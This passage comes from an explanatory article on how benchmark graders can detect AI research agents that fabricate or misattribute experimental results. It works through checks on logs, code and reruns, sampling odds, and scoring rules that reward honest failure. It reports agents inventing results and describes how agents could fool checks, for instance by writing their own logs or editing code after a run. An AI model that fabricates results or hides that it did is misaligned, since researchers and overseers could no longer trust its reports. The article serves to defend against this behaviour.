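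2. Find the matching entry in the result files and compare its label with the claim.
3. Find the log of the run that produced the entry, and identify the script and the version of the code. A real training run normally leaves a record of falling losses and takes a plausible amount of time.
4. Read the script. Look for results written as constants, random numbers used as measurements, and code that creates substitute data when a file fails to load.
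5. Rerun a sample of the experiments in a clean container, and choose the sample after the agent has finished.
6. If the agent reports that an experiment failed, check the failure in the same way and accept it as an outcome.

Many legitimate experiments use synthetic data to test a method under known conditions. It becomes a problem when the paper describes it as real data, or when the script makes up the results instead of measuring them.

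### One table cell

Suppose a table in an agent's paper lists 78.4% as the mean accuracy, over three seeds, of an image classifier trained with rotated photographs.

The result files contain the value 0.784, but it is labeled "seed 1". The other two seeds scored 0.761 and 0.755, and the mean of all three is 0.767. A simple check that only searches the files for 0.784 would accept the cell.

The logs show three complete training runs. The script loads the real photographs and contains no hard-coded results. A rerun with the second seed gives 76.0%, close to the recorded 76.1%. The experiment is therefore real, but the cell is misattributed because it gives the best seed's result as the average.

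The correction matters. If the classifier trained without rotated photographs averaged 77.0%, the paper's apparent gain of 1.4 points becomes a loss of 0.3.

Now suppose the paper gives the correct mean of 76.7%, but all three logs end with a memory error after a few seconds. A separate script wrote 0.784, 0.761 and 0.755 into the result file. The cell matches the file and has the right label, but the result is fabricated, and a grader can detect this only by checking the logs and the code.

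### What each check misses

No single check would have caught both versions of this cell and explained what was wrong.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | Numbers with no source | Misattributed numbers and chance matches |
| Comparing labels | Numbers from the wrong run or metric | Invented values with correct labels |
| Reading the logs | Runs that crashed or never started | Logs that the agent wrote itself |
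| Reading the code | Constants and simulated results | Code that the agent changed after the run |
| Rerunning the experiment | Results that the code can't reproduce | Fake results that the script generates again |

A script that simulates its results with a fixed random seed will give exactly the same numbers every time, while a real experiment on a GPU may vary slightly. A successful rerun can therefore be misleading, and the person who reruns the script also has to read it to check whether the results are simulated.

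Checking only a sample saves time but can miss isolated inventions. Suppose 3 of the 60 numbers in a paper are invented. A random check of 10 numbers has a 43% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.43.

Checking 30 numbers raises the chance to 88%. A grader with little time should check every number the main conclusion depends on, then sample from the rest.

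Tracing the numbers in a paper back to real runs doesn't show whether the agent left out runs that went badly. A log kept by the environment can reveal the missing runs, but someone still has to decide whether leaving them out was reasonable.

### What an honest failure should score

If an agent gets zero for reporting that an experiment failed, inventing a result can only help its score. Let V be the score for an apparently successful experiment, H the score for an honest report of failure, and q the probability that the checks detect an invention. If a detected invention scores zero, inventing earns (1 − q)V on average, so honesty pays better only when

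H > (1 − q)V.

If an undetected invented result earns 100 points (V) and checks catch 80% of invented results (q), an honest failure must earn more than 20 points (H) to score better than inventing a result does on average. With the same detection rate, a benchmark could instead give honest failures zero points and deduct more than 25 points for each invented result it detects. It should deduct points only after a person confirms that the result was invented, because automated checks often fail to verify genuine numbers.

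An agent taking a test may not know how the benchmark will score it, so this incentive may not explain the fabrications in MLR-Bench. The incentive matters more if developers train agents on the scores, as Chen and colleagues suggest doing with their judge. Training would then favour whatever behaviour earns the most points, including fabricating results that the judge fails to catch.

If a benchmark gives credit for failure, an agent could give up early and still collect points. In 34 of the 64 projects that Lee and colleagues inspected, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement but reported the shortfall or carried on instead of trying to fix it. A benchmark can require evidence of a serious attempt, such as the error messages, the repairs the agent tried and the likely cause of the failure, and still give less credit than for a completed experiment.

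It can also avoid choosing a value for H by publishing the outcomes separately. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 experiments:

| Agent | Valid results | Honest failures | False results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Second | 35 | 5 | 60 |

The second agent has more valid results and would lead a ranking that counted only those. But the first agent's claims of success are right 75% of the time (30 of 40), compared with 37% for the second agent's (35 of 95). A researcher who can't check every result would be better off with the first.
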